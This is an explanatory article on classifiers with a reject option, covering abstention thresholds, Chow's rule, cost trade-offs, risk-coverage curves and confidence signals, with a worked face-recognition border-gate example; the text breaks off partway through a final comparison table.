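# Abstention and Reject Options in Safety-Critical Classifiers

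## What it means for a classifier to decline to decide

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, tissue scans into healthy or diseased, or pairs of photographs into "same person" or "different people". Most classifiers give an answer for every input, but some can return no decision when an input is too ambiguous or too poor to judge. Engineers call this ability a reject option, and each use of it is an abstention. Researchers have studied reject options since at least 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) attributes the renewed interest to the spread of applications, some of them in fields such as medical diagnosis where a wrong answer can do serious harm. Abstaining prevents some of those wrong answers, but it leaves people to deal with the undecided cases. For example, a user may have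 to try again or find a document, or a specialist may have more cases to review.

An airport gate with face recognition shows the parts of such a system at work. In the UK, the traveller stands on footprints marked on the floor, looks up into a camera and keeps still until a green light comes on, according to the government's *e-Passport Gate Guidance*. Software then compares the live picture with the photograph on the passport's chip. Imagine a gate with three possible responses: it opens, it refuses entry, or its screen tells the traveller to look at the camera again. Opening and refusing are decisions. The request for another look is an abstention, because the system has reached neither a yes nor a no. (Actual gates are milder than this one. When a UK gate stays shut, a host directs the traveller to a Border Force officer, so the machine by itself turns nobody away from the country.)

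### One threshold, two kinds of error

The comparison produces a comparison score, which on the imagined gate runs from 0 to 100. A higher score means that the two faces look more alike. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions. If the score is at or above the threshold, the gate declares a match and opens. If it is below, the gate declares a non-match. These terms come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the language of biometrics, which is the automated recognition of people from bodily or behavioural traits. A match is only the system's decision. The standard uses "mated" for pairs of pictures that really come from the same person, whether or not the system declares a match.

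The verdict can be wrong in two ways. In a false match, the gate matches an impostor to someone else's passport and lets them through. In a false non-match, it fails to match a traveller to their own passport. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of single comparisons between different people that result in a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of single comparisons between a person and their own record that result in a non-match.

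No threshold avoids both errors, because the scores overlap. A person's score against their own passport photo varies with the light, the angle and the age of the photo, and some strangers look alike. The table gives invented results for 1,000 comparisons, 500 between two pictures of the same person and 500 between pictures of different people.

| Score | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
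| 0–39 | 5 | 440 |
| 40–49 | 15 | 45 |
| 50–59 | 40 | 12 |
| 60–100 | 440 | 3 |

With the threshold at 50, the gate wrongly matches 15 pairs and wrongly fails to match 20, which gives an FMR of 3% and an FNMR of 4%. Raising the threshold to 60 cuts the false matches to 3 but triples the false non-matches to 60. Lowering it to 40 cuts the false non-matches to 5 but lets in 60 impostors. The pairs that score between 50 and 59 include both genuine travellers and impostors, and a threshold can only treat them all alike. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) calls this relationship, in which moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, the detection error trade-off. A better camera or algorithm can reduce the overlap between the two columns of the table.

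Official requirements therefore state the two rates as a pair. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) covers the Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU, and requires face verification there to keep the FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. The 2015 *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, from the EU's border agency Frontex, give a looser pair, with a false accept rate of 0.1% or less and a false reject rate that should not exceed 5%. Frontex recommends computing the false accept rate from at least 30,000 single comparisons between different travellers, so in ISO/IEC's terms it is an FMR. The ISO/IEC standards use "false accept rate" (FAR) and "false reject rate" (FRR) only for whole transactions. An attempt is one presentation to the sensor, and a transaction is the series of attempts that ends when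 the system lets the user through or turns them away. The same gate can have quite different error rates for attempts and transactions.

### A second threshold and the undecided band

The gate could instead use two thresholds, 40 and 60. It would open for scores of 60 or above, refuse scores below 40, and tell the traveller to look again for any score in between. Under the ISO/IEC biometric vocabulary, a comparison may sometimes end in a decision of "undetermined" instead of match or non-match. The same 1,000 comparisons would give the following results.

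| Rule | Decided | False matches | False non-matches | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 40 | 1,000 | 60 | 5 | 100% | 6.5% |
| One threshold at 50 | 1,000 | 15 | 20 | 100% | 3.5% |
| One threshold at 60 | 1,000 | 3 | 60 | 100% | 6.3% |
| Two thresholds, 40 and 60 | 888 | 3 | 5 | 88.8% | 0.9% |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier gives a decision, here 888 of 1,000. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs, here 8 of 888. With two thresholds, the gate has as few false matches as the strict setting and as few false non-matches as the lenient one, which is impossible with a single threshold.

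Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write such a system as a pair of functions. The classifier *f* assigns a class to an input *X*. The selection function *g* equals 1 if the system gives out that answer and 0 if it abstains. With *Y* as the true class, and with every error counting the same:

coverage = P(*g*(*X*) = 1)

selective risk = P(*f*(*X*) ≠ *Y* | *g*(*X*) = 1)

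When some errors are worse than others, the average loss over the decided inputs replaces the error rate. The definitions also apply beyond faces. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies them to language models that may leave a question unanswered. The same tradeoff exists there, since a more selective system can err less but answers fewer questions.

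The gate sent the 112 comparisons in the undecided band back for another look. With a single threshold at 50, it would have judged 85 of them correctly and 27 wrongly. Abstention therefore prevented 27 errors but delayed 85 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error and a delay each cause.

The gain also depends on abstaining from the cases the gate would probably get wrong. If the gate with one threshold at 50 had abstained on 112 comparisons at random, its error rate on the remainder would have stayed at about 3.5%. A low selective risk also means little unless coverage is reported too, since a gate that never decided would make no errors.

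Abstention also complicates the reporting of FMR and FNMR. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, these rates include only completed comparisons and exclude "failures to decide", but the vocabulary also lists "undetermined" as a kind of decision. The gate with two thresholds has an FMR of 3 in 443 (0.68%) if the tester excludes undecided cases, or 3 in 500 (0.6%) if the tester includes them. The gap is small here but grows as the band between the thresholds widens, so anyone comparing two products needs to know how the testers counted undecided cases.

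### Ambiguity and novelty

There are two reasons for a classifier to abstain, and a middling score is a reliable sign of only one of them.

An input is ambiguous when the classes overlap at that point, so that inputs just like it sometimes belong to one class and sometimes to the other. Identical twins are a clear example at a passport gate, because a live picture of one twin may resemble the other's passport photograph about as closely as two pictures of one person resemble each other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) reported on how well face recognition algorithms distinguish twins. Old photographs create a milder form of the problem. The UK government's *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists a changed appearance among the common reasons a traveller cannot proceed.

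More training data will not resolve this kind of overlap. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that the input can be seen as missing a feature that would distinguish the classes. The remedy is then a different kind of evidence, such as a fingerprint, which differs even between identical twins.

The surveys define ambiguity slightly differently. Hendrickx and colleagues also include the mistakes of a model too simple for its task, such as one that can only draw a straight line between two classes whose true border is curved. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the choice of model as a separate source of uncertainty and use "ambiguity" only for the randomness that remains whatever model one picks. The distinction has some practical importance because a more flexible model may fix a bad border, but it cannot distinguish twins who look the same in the photograph.

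A classifier may also decline to decide because an input is novel, meaning that it is unlike the training data. For example, if the developers used only pictures taken in even indoor light, an airport could create novel inputs by installing the gate beside a glass wall that lets in low winter sun. Frontex recommends testing gates under different sunlight conditions because the light changes over the day and the year. Hendrickx and colleagues list other causes of novelty, including broken sensors, gradual drift in the data, and images made to mislead the classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana give a medical example, in which a system withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

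Novel inputs are harder to guard against because their scores can fall outside the undecided band. Ambiguous inputs lie close to the border between the classes, so their scores tend to fall in the middle. A novel input can lie far from the border, where its score looks like a clear match or a clear non-match. The gate by the glass wall might give a sunlit face a score of 8 and refuse the person outright. To catch such cases, the system needs a separate measure of how far an input lies from the training data. More data does help with novelty, because once the developers have added enough sunlit faces, a sunlit face is no longer novel, though it may still be ambiguous.

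### Two meanings of "reject"

In machine learning, rejecting an input means giving no decision on it. Hendrickx and colleagues add a rejection symbol to the model's ordinary outputs, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) similarly adds a rejection label to the set of labels. In biometrics, however, a rejection is a decision against the user. ISO/IEC define a false rejection as the rejection of a claim that the system should have accepted.

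The word "accept" is ambiguous in the same way. When the gate gives a traveller a score of 5 and refuses entry, a machine learning researcher would say the system accepted the input, because it output its prediction, while a biometrics engineer would say it rejected the traveller. The gate with two thresholds has a "reject rate" of 11% in the machine learning sense, because 112 of the 1,000 comparisons ended without a decision, but a border official might read that figure as the share of travellers the gate turns away.

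Using "abstention" for no decision and "denial" for a decision against the user avoids confusing the two meanings of "reject." The term "reject option" is too well established to replace, and it always refers to abstention.

Even within biometrics, the terms can be ambiguous. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* reports that Jim Wayman, the principal UK expert in the working group behind the vocabulary, told a workshop that the meanings of "false acceptance" and "false rejection" depend on what a person claims. A traveller at a gate claims to be the person in the passport, so a false match leads to a false acceptance. If someone truthfully claims never to have registered in a database, a false match leads to a false rejection. FMR and FNMR are safer terms because they describe only the comparison, not the claim. Wayman expects a new edition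 of the vocabulary in 2027.

### What follows an abstention

When a classifier controlling a gate abstains, the person waiting there still needs a decision. The system can request another attempt, switch to a fallback check or refer the case to a human expert, and each option has different drawbacks.

Another attempt is usually the least burdensome way to handle an undecided case. Frontex allows about one second to capture a frame and one more to compare it. In its recommended process, the gate keeps capturing and comparing until it finds a match or the time runs out. Until then, any score below the threshold leads to another picture, so even the lowest scores count as undecided. Retrying delays the traveller by a few seconds and reduces security, because an impostor also gets another try. It helps only if something changes between attempts, such as the traveller taking off a hat or looking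 straight at the camera. It doesn't help with twins, because a second picture is as ambiguous as the first.

A fallback is a slower check, often of a different kind, such as a PIN, an identity document or a fingerprint. Some users cannot complete it. For example, some travellers cannot provide a usable fingerprint image because of a disability or very weak fingerprints, and Frontex expects this rate to stay below 3%. The standards call this a failure to acquire, which means that the attempt yields no usable sample for the system to compare.

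When a human expert takes over the case, the abstention is a deferral. In a letter about the UK gates, Border Force describes a manual check by an officer at a designated referrals desk. Deferral requires trained staff. Besides the referrals officer, *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2023) describes a roving officer who oversees the queue and a monitoring officer who supervises the gates from a screen. Human checks also have weaknesses, and inspectors at three ports found that distractions and inconsistent deployment hampered the operation. Selective risk excludes the expert's mistakes because it covers only the cases the machine decided. If the officers misjudged 4 of the 112 undecided cases in the example, there would be 12 errors in total, but the gate's selective risk would still be 0.9%.

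## When abstaining costs less than deciding

A classifier should abstain when the delay is likely to do less harm than a decision would. To make this a rule, a designer needs the probability that a decision would be wrong and a number for the harm each outcome would do. C. K. Chow studied the problem in a 1957 paper on character recognition and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow assumed that the probabilities of all classes are known exactly. Real classifiers estimate them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors.

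### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, an abstention costs *d* and a correct decision costs nothing. For a given input, let *m* be the probability of the most likely class. If the classifier picks that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so deciding costs 1 − *m* on average. Abstaining costs *d* whatever the true class is. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when 1 − *m* > *d*, or equivalently when

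*m* < 1 − *d*

If a delay does a tenth as much harm as an error, the classifier should decide only when it is at least 90% sure. At 80%, the average harm from deciding would be 0.2 times that of an error, compared with 0.1 for abstaining.

With two classes, abstaining never lowers the expected loss once *d* reaches 1/2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the more likely class has a probability of at least 1/2, and choosing it gives an expected loss of at most 1/2. With more classes, the limit is higher because the most likely class can have a lower probability. A classifier for the ten digits could assign its best guess a probability as low as 10%, so abstaining can lower the expected loss for any *d* below 0.9.

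We can use the rule to decide whether the passport gate from the previous section should have a second threshold. Suppose the gate's decision can depend only on which of four score bands a comparison falls into. We can then calculate the chance of error in each band from the invented results for 1,000 comparisons.

| Score | Better guess | Chance that the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | Different people | 1.1% |
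| 40–49 | Different people | 25% |
| 50–59 | Same person | 23.1% |
| 60–100 | Same person | 0.7% |

If *d* is 0.1, the gate should abstain on both middle bands, which gives thresholds of 40 and 60. The 8 errors and 112 abstentions then produce a total loss of 19.2, compared with 35 for the gate that always decides. If *d* is 0.24, the gate should abstain only on the band from 40 to 49. If *d* is 0.25 or more, it should always decide. Abstention stops reducing the loss well before *d* reaches the theoretical limit of 1/2 because every band has an error rate below 1/2.

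### When one error is worse than the other

Chow's rule in this form charges the same for every error. At a border, letting an impostor through is usually worse than turning a genuine traveller away. Let C_FA be the cost of accepting an impostor, C_FR the cost of denying a genuine user and C_R the cost of abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the user is genuine, the three possible responses have these average costs:

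| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − *p*) × C_FA |
| Deny | *p* × C_FR |
| Abstain | C_R |

Accepting costs less than abstaining when (1 − *p*) × C_FA < C_R, which means *p* > 1 − C_R/C_FA. Denying costs less than abstaining when *p* < C_R/C_FR. The system should abstain when *p* is between these two thresholds.

There is only room between them if the lower threshold really is lower, so that C_R/C_FR < 1 − C_R/C_FA. Rearranging gives

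C_R < (C_FA × C_FR) / (C_FA + C_FR)

The right-hand side is the highest average cost a forced decision can have. When both errors cost 1, it equals 1/2, which is the limit in Chow's rule.

Suppose a false accept costs 1,000, a wrongful denial costs 20 and a request for another look costs 1. The gate should accept when *p* is above 0.999 and deny when *p* is below 0.05. The abstention band between these thresholds shrinks as C_R, the cost of abstaining, rises towards its limit of 20,000/1,020, or about 19.6.

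| C_R | Deny below | Accept above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.490 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.985 | 0.235 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.981 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.980 | none |

In the last row, the gate decides every case with a single threshold of about 0.98. Raising the abstention cost C_R turns abstentions mainly into denials, because the lower threshold moves 50 times as fast as the upper one. With C_R at 15, the gate would deny a traveller who is 70% likely to be genuine.

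These thresholds apply to the probability *p*, not to the comparison score. The same score can correspond to different values of *p*, depending on how common impostors are. In the example, half of the 1,000 comparisons were between different people, but impostors are presumably much rarer at an airport. The next table applies the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.999 to the same score bands, first with impostors making up half of all users and then with one impostor in 1,000.

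| Score | *p* if half are impostors | Response | *p* if 1 in 1,000 is an impostor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 0.011 | Deny | 0.919 | Abstain |
| 40–49 | 0.250 | Abstain | 0.997 | Abstain |
| 50–59 | 0.769 | Abstain | 0.9997 | Accept |
| 60–100 | 0.993 | Abstain | 0.99999 | Accept |

The gate never opens when half of the users are impostors, although finer scores might let it accept its best matches. It never denies anyone when impostors are rare, because even a very low score is more likely to come from a genuine traveller with a bad photograph. The UK gates already leave all refusals to officers, which these figures would justify. Using a fixed sum for C_R is a simplification, since another attempt gives an impostor another chance.

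So far a correct decision has been worth nothing. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, gives it a benefit, which the system forgoes when it abstains. If B_A is the benefit of correctly accepting and B_D the benefit of correctly denying, Tortorella's condition for a band to exist amounts to

(B_A + C_R) × (B_D + C_R) < (C_FA − C_R) × (C_FR − C_R)

as long as abstaining costs less than either error. Setting both benefits to zero brings back the earlier condition. The larger the benefits, the harder it is for abstention to pay.

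Tortorella tried seven sets of costs on the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes, and kept the cost of abstaining at 12.5. In the first four sets, a missed case cost 50 and a false alarm 25. None of them produced an abstention band, even when the gain from a correct decision was only 50 for a sick patient and 25 for a healthy one. Doubling the error costs produced a narrow one. When a missed case cost 400 and a false alarm 200, the best rule abstained on 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of the healthy ones, but still reduced the average loss per patient from 40.0 to 26.1. The test set had fewer than 154 patients, so the percentages are rough, but they show that the amount of abstention depends strongly on the costs.

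### Doing without a price

The cost of abstaining is often the hardest to set. It is hard to say how much a traveller would value not being called aside in front of a queue, or a patient not waiting a week for a specialist. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that errors and abstentions may not even have the same units. For example, a screening clinic might measure errors in missed cancers and abstentions in hours of a radiologist's time.

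Some comparisons need no price at all. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, assume only that an abstention never costs more than an error. They then identify three situations in which one way of abstaining beats another on the same inputs:

- Both abstain equally often, but one gets more of its decisions right.
- Both make the same number of correct decisions, but one abstains more often and so makes fewer errors.
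- Both make the same number of errors, but one abstains less often.

Abstaining more often is an advantage in the second case because each extra abstention replaces an error, and an abstention is no worse than an error.

In other cases, the choice depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error, but a rough estimate may be enough. The gate's second threshold prevented 27 errors but added 112 abstentions, so it is worth using if an abstention is less than 27/112, or about 0.24, times as bad as an error. An airport that is confident a second look is less than a tenth as bad as an error doesn't need to know the exact figure.

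Two other formulations set a target instead of a penalty for abstaining. In the first, the designer fixes the coverage and looks for the rule with the lowest selective risk. This suits a clinic whose specialists have time to review only one scan in ten, which leaves the classifier to decide the other 90%. In the second, the designer fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and looks for the rule with the greatest coverage. A regulator that allows at most 1% of automated decisions to be wrong would use this formulation. Franc and colleagues call the first the bounded-abstention model and the second the bounded-improvement model, and credit both to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, which treated a special case with two classes.

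Franc and colleagues prove that the three problems have solutions of the same form, whether the designer starts from a price, a coverage or a risk. The best available classifier for deciding everything remains the best one to use, so the designer can choose it first and add the abstentions afterwards. For each input *x*, let *r*(*x*) be the expected cost of that classifier's decision, which is just its chance of error when all errors cost 1. There is then some threshold α such that an optimal rule

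- decides if *r*(*x*) < α
- abstains if *r*(*x*) > α
- decides with some fixed probability if *r*(*x*) = α.

Suppose a rule decides a case with a 20% chance of error and abstains on an equally common case with a 5% chance. Swapping the two reduces errors without changing coverage. An optimal rule leaves no such swap available, so it decides the safest cases first. The three problems differ only in where the rule stops. If each abstention carries a fixed penalty, the threshold α equals that penalty. If coverage is fixed, the rule stops once it has decided enough cases. If risk is fixed, it keeps adding cases until their average error rate reaches the limit.

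The swap argument also works for a suboptimal classifier, as long as the designer can rank its decisions by their chance of error. The random choice at the threshold matters only when many inputs share the same risk. If risks vary continuously, ties are so rare that the designer can ignore them.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, so a designer can see all the available compromises at once. To draw one, a tester sorts the inputs from least to most doubtful, adds them in that order and recalculates the error rate at each step. The steps for the gate's 1,000 comparisons are as follows.

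| Scores decided | Comparisons decided | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100 | 443 | 3 | 44.3% | 0.7% |
| The above and 0–39 | 888 | 8 | 88.8% | 0.9% |
| The above and 50–59 | 940 | 20 | 94.0% | 2.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 35 | 100% | 3.5% |

Suppose the airport requires coverage of at least 90%. The two safest bands supply 888 decisions, so the gate must also decide 12 of the 52 comparisons in the band from 50 to 59. It picks them at random because it has no basis for ranking them. About 2.8 of the 12 will be wrong, which brings the selective risk to 1.2%.

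Suppose instead that the airport will accept a selective risk of 2%. The gate can then decide 89% of the cases in the 50 to 59 band, which brings coverage to 93.4%. Each of those added decisions has a 23% chance of being wrong, more than ten times the permitted average. A limit on selective risk constrains only the average error rate, so a traveller with a doubtful score may still receive a decision that is quite likely to be wrong. The gate could not meet a limit of 0.5% at any coverage, because even the safest band has an error rate of 0.7%.

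The returns from abstaining diminish quickly. Starting from full coverage, the first 112 abstentions remove 27 errors, or one for every four abstentions. The next 445 remove only 5, or one for every 89. An airport that settles on 88.8% coverage implicitly assigns a loss to abstaining, and its choice makes sense only if that loss is between 1.1% and 23.1% of the loss from an error. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, an earlier version of this work by Franc and Prusa, gives an explicit formula connecting the loss from abstaining to the target risk. A target risk is easier to state than a loss, but it is worth calculating the loss it implies and checking whether that loss is defensible.

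Chow's 1970 paper shows how to draw the curve without checking the true answers. The designer only needs to know what share of inputs the classifier would abstain on at every possible threshold. Raising the threshold from a 10% to an 11% chance of error, for example, adds inputs to the decided group that are wrong between 10% and 11% of the time. Adding up the errors from each small increase gives the total number of errors. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

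Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the average selective risk for a target coverage chosen uniformly at random. It therefore gives 10% coverage as much weight as 95% coverage, although no airport would install a gate that abstained on nine in ten travellers. The part of the curve near the intended coverage is a better guide for choosing a product.

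### How much a few abstentions can buy

In the example, abstaining on 11% of the comparisons removed 77% of the errors. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024) show in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* that the trade-off between abstentions and errors can be far better when the class distributions have a suitable shape.

Their model has two equally common classes and one measurement per input. The measurements for each class follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. One curve has its centre at Δ and the other at −Δ, so the natural border lies at zero. A classifier that always decides makes an error when a measurement strays more than Δ from its own centre, across the border. To bring the error rate down to a very small target δ, the classes need a separation Δ of roughly

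*L* = √(2 log(1/δ))

If the classifier abstains on any measurement within a distance *t* of the border, an error requires a measurement to stray by Δ + *t*, so the target is met when Δ + *t* is about *L*. The classifier still decides most inputs as long as the centres of the two curves lie outside the undecided band, so *t* must be smaller than Δ. Both conditions can hold if Δ is more than half of *L*. As the target δ shrinks, the share of inputs on which the classifier must abstain therefore tends to zero when Δ is above half of *L* and to 100% when it is below.

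For a target of one error per million decisions, *L* is about 5.26. The normal distribution then gives these figures:

| Δ as a share of *L* | Error rate with no abstentions | Abstentions needed to reach one error per million |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| 60% | 0.08% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.43% | 34% |
| 40% | 1.8% | 81% |

In the first row, abstaining on fewer than one input in 1,000 makes errors 40 times rarer, but by the last row the classifier has to abstain on four inputs out of five. The change is gradual at this target and would become abrupt only at much smaller targets.

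This trade-off depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make it very rare for a measurement to fall far on the wrong side of the border. In real data, a few mislabelled records, or a few pairs of strangers who look almost identical, could produce errors far from the border, and abstaining near the border would not catch them.

A more general result in the same paper does not assume bell curves. When the class probabilities are known, the lowest achievable selective risk changes continuously and never rises as the share of abstentions grows. Every reachable target therefore has a smallest share of abstentions that achieves it. Any target above zero is reachable if, for every level of certainty below 100%, the classifier can be at least that certain on some share of inputs, however small. The gate in the example does not meet this condition because even its best band has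 a 0.7% error rate.

In practice the class probabilities are unknown, so Ndaoud and colleagues set the threshold from data. They train a model on one part of the data and sort the rest by the model's confidence. Among the thresholds whose error rate on this second part meets the target, they choose the one with the fewest abstentions. They warn that this does not guarantee the target error rate with a finite amount of data, because the same records are used to both choose and check the threshold. A threshold may meet the target partly by luck, so anyone who has to promise a certain error rate needs a further check.

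### A separate limit for each error

Selective risk can be very low even when the error rate for one class is very high. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a gate that opens for everyone has full coverage and a selective risk of only 0.1%, but it lets in every impostor. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease, where a classifier that declares everyone healthy is almost always right.

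One remedy is to limit the error rate for each class separately. Lowering one rate can raise the other, so a single threshold may not meet both limits. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, use abstention to meet both limits and look for the rule that does so with the fewest abstentions.

Their method learns two regions, one for each class. In a screening test with error limits of 5%, the "healthy" region has to contain at least 95% of healthy patients and the "ill" region at least 95% of ill ones. A patient who falls in only one region receives that diagnosis. Where the regions overlap, either diagnosis is plausible and the classifier abstains, so the method is designed to make the overlap as small as possible. A patient who falls in neither region is still assigned to one of the classes by default. This makes sense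 for counting errors, but such a patient may well be unlike those in the training data.

Ndaoud and colleagues also set separate limits, but they divide the number of ill patients whom the classifier declares healthy by the number of ill patients it classified. Kalan and colleagues divide by all ill patients, including those on whom it abstained. If a classifier abstains on 80 of 100 ill patients and misses 4 of the other 20, the error rate is 20% by Ndaoud's measure and 4% by Kalan's. The classifier would meet a 5% limit only by Kalan's measure, so the designer needs to specify which measure the limit uses.

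Ndaoud and colleagues find the thresholds by fixing the share of abstentions and sliding the undecided band along the probability scale. Among the positions that meet the first limit, they pick the one with the lowest rate of the other error. They then look for the smallest share of abstentions that also meets the second limit. Simply widening the band of an existing rule may not help, because it can remove correct decisions as well as wrong ones. The rates are also hard to estimate when the classifier decides only a few members of one class. As with the single target, the procedure gives no guarantee for finite data.

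Kalan and colleagues prove guarantees for finite data if the family of rules the method chooses from is not too flexible, some rules in the family can meet both limits, and the data include examples of both classes. A learned rule may still exceed each limit by a small margin, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples from the class that the limit applies to. Quadrupling the number of ill patients in the data would about halve the margin for missed illness. Adding healthy volunteers would not reduce that margin, so a rare disease needs a study large enough to include many ill patients.

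This margin is hard to avoid. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which any fixed rule that keeps strictly below both limits must abstain on every input, although a rule exactly at the limits would never need to. They avoid the margin by randomising. With a small probability, the system replaces a learned region with one that covers every possible input, which increases abstentions and reduces errors. The limits then hold without a margin, but only on average over the random choices. The number of unnecessary abstentions falls with the square root of the amount of data, and no other method can do much better in the worst case.

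Kalan and colleagues compared neural networks trained this way with J. Lei's 2014 method, setting both limits at 5%. These are the averages over ten runs for one version of their method.

| Task | Abstentions, Kalan and colleagues | Abstentions, Lei | Error in each class, Kalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased spines | 25.9% | 35.1% | 4.7% and 5.4% |
| Two types of particle shower | 43.3% | 59.7% | 4.2% and 4.9% |
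| Nasal or oral vowels | 44.8% | 56.1% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Two conditions of an electric motor | 1.7% | 28.3% | 4.4% and 5.4% |

The new method abstained less often on all four tasks. Some of its error rates were slightly above 5%, as the theory allows. The spine results are the least certain. Each run had only 93 test patients, and Lei's method made fewer errors on one of the classes, so part of its higher abstention rate may come from stricter decisions. Abstention rates varied more between tasks than between methods. With the same two limits, the motor test could decide almost every case, while the spine test would have sent about a quarter of the patients to a specialist.

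## How a classifier recognises what it should not decide

Chow's rule compares the penalty for abstaining with the chance that a decision would be wrong. Nobody knows that chance exactly for a particular face or scan, so a classifier must estimate it from one of several signals. Each signal yields a confidence score, which should be high for safe decisions and low for doubtful ones. The signals differ in how much computing they need and in which mistakes they miss.

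### The highest softmax probability

A neural network classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a network gives "same person" a logit of 3 and "different people" a logit of 1, the softmax probabilities are 88% and 12%. The simplest confidence score is the highest of these, here 88%, which the network already computes.

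The probability a classifier assigns to its prediction is often too high. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, trained a simple classifier on two clouds of points and then moved the clouds closer together. Even when the clouds overlapped heavily, the classifier assigned high probabilities to its predictions across large areas where the two classes were mixed.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. Chow's rule depends on calibration. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.1, so the rule decides when confidence is at least 90%. If the classifier is right on only 75% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence, deciding one of them has an average loss of 0.25, two and a half times the loss from abstaining.

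Engineers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, fitted on labelled data that the network did not train on. For example, dividing logits of 3 and 1 by 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. However, temperature scaling does little to change which inputs the classifier abstains on. With two classes, the highest probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so dividing every gap by the same number leaves the inputs in the same order of confidence. With more classes, some inputs can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It made the probabilities more accurate but left the trade-off between coverage and errors largely unchanged.

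Calibration matters most when the designer sets the abstention threshold by weighing the harm of abstaining against the harm of an error. If the designer instead fixes the coverage, which is the fraction of inputs the classifier decides, the scores only need to rank inputs correctly by how likely the classifier is to be right. Some calibration methods damage this ranking. Histogram binning, for example, gives the same score to every input whose original score falls within a range, so the classifier can only choose at random which of them to abstain on.

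A perfect confidence ranking would place every wrong answer below every correct one, so a classifier with 92.9% accuracy would make no errors at 90% coverage. Rabanser's network had that accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, but ranking its answers by highest softmax probability gave only 96.4% accuracy at 90% coverage. When the network decided only the 10% of images with the highest scores, 1.3% of its answers were still wrong. No threshold on this score can remove those errors without also rejecting nearly all the correct answers.

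### Disagreement between models

Combining several networks can expose some mistakes that a single network would make with high confidence. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points, average their softmax probabilities and use the highest average as the confidence score. Suppose five networks assign "same person" probabilities of 97%, 95%, 90%, 40% and 38%. The first network alone would have chosen "same person" with 97% confidence, but the ensemble's confidence is only 72%.

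An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computing of a single network, in training and for every decision. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computing by running one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. Both methods depend on disagreement between the versions, so they miss errors that all the versions share. If every network has learned from the same photographs that a dark background means "different people", they will all make that mistake.

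Rabanser obtains a similar signal from a single training run. A network learns in many small steps, and developers often save copies of it along the way, known as checkpoints. Networks tend to settle on easy inputs early and to keep changing their answers on hard ones. The method uses this as follows:

1. Run the new input through each of the *T* saved checkpoints.
2. Set *a*ₜ to 1 if checkpoint *t* gives a different class from the final network, and to 0 otherwise.
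3. Add up the disagreements, giving later ones more weight: *s* = Σₜ (*t*/*T*)ᵏ × *a*ₜ
4. Abstain if *s* is above a threshold.

With ten checkpoints and *k* = 2, an input whose predicted class differed from the final prediction only at the first two checkpoints scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that differed only at the eighth and ninth scores 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Values of *k* from 1 to 3 worked best in Rabanser's tests.

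The table compares the signals on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs. Rabanser matched all the methods to the same accuracy at full coverage (75.1% on CIFAR-100 and 77.6% on Stanford Cars), so any difference comes from how they rank the inputs.

| Confidence signal | Training runs | Network runs per decision | CIFAR-100 accuracy at 80% coverage | Stanford Cars accuracy at 80% coverage |
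|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 1 | 1 | 82.1% | 87.6% |
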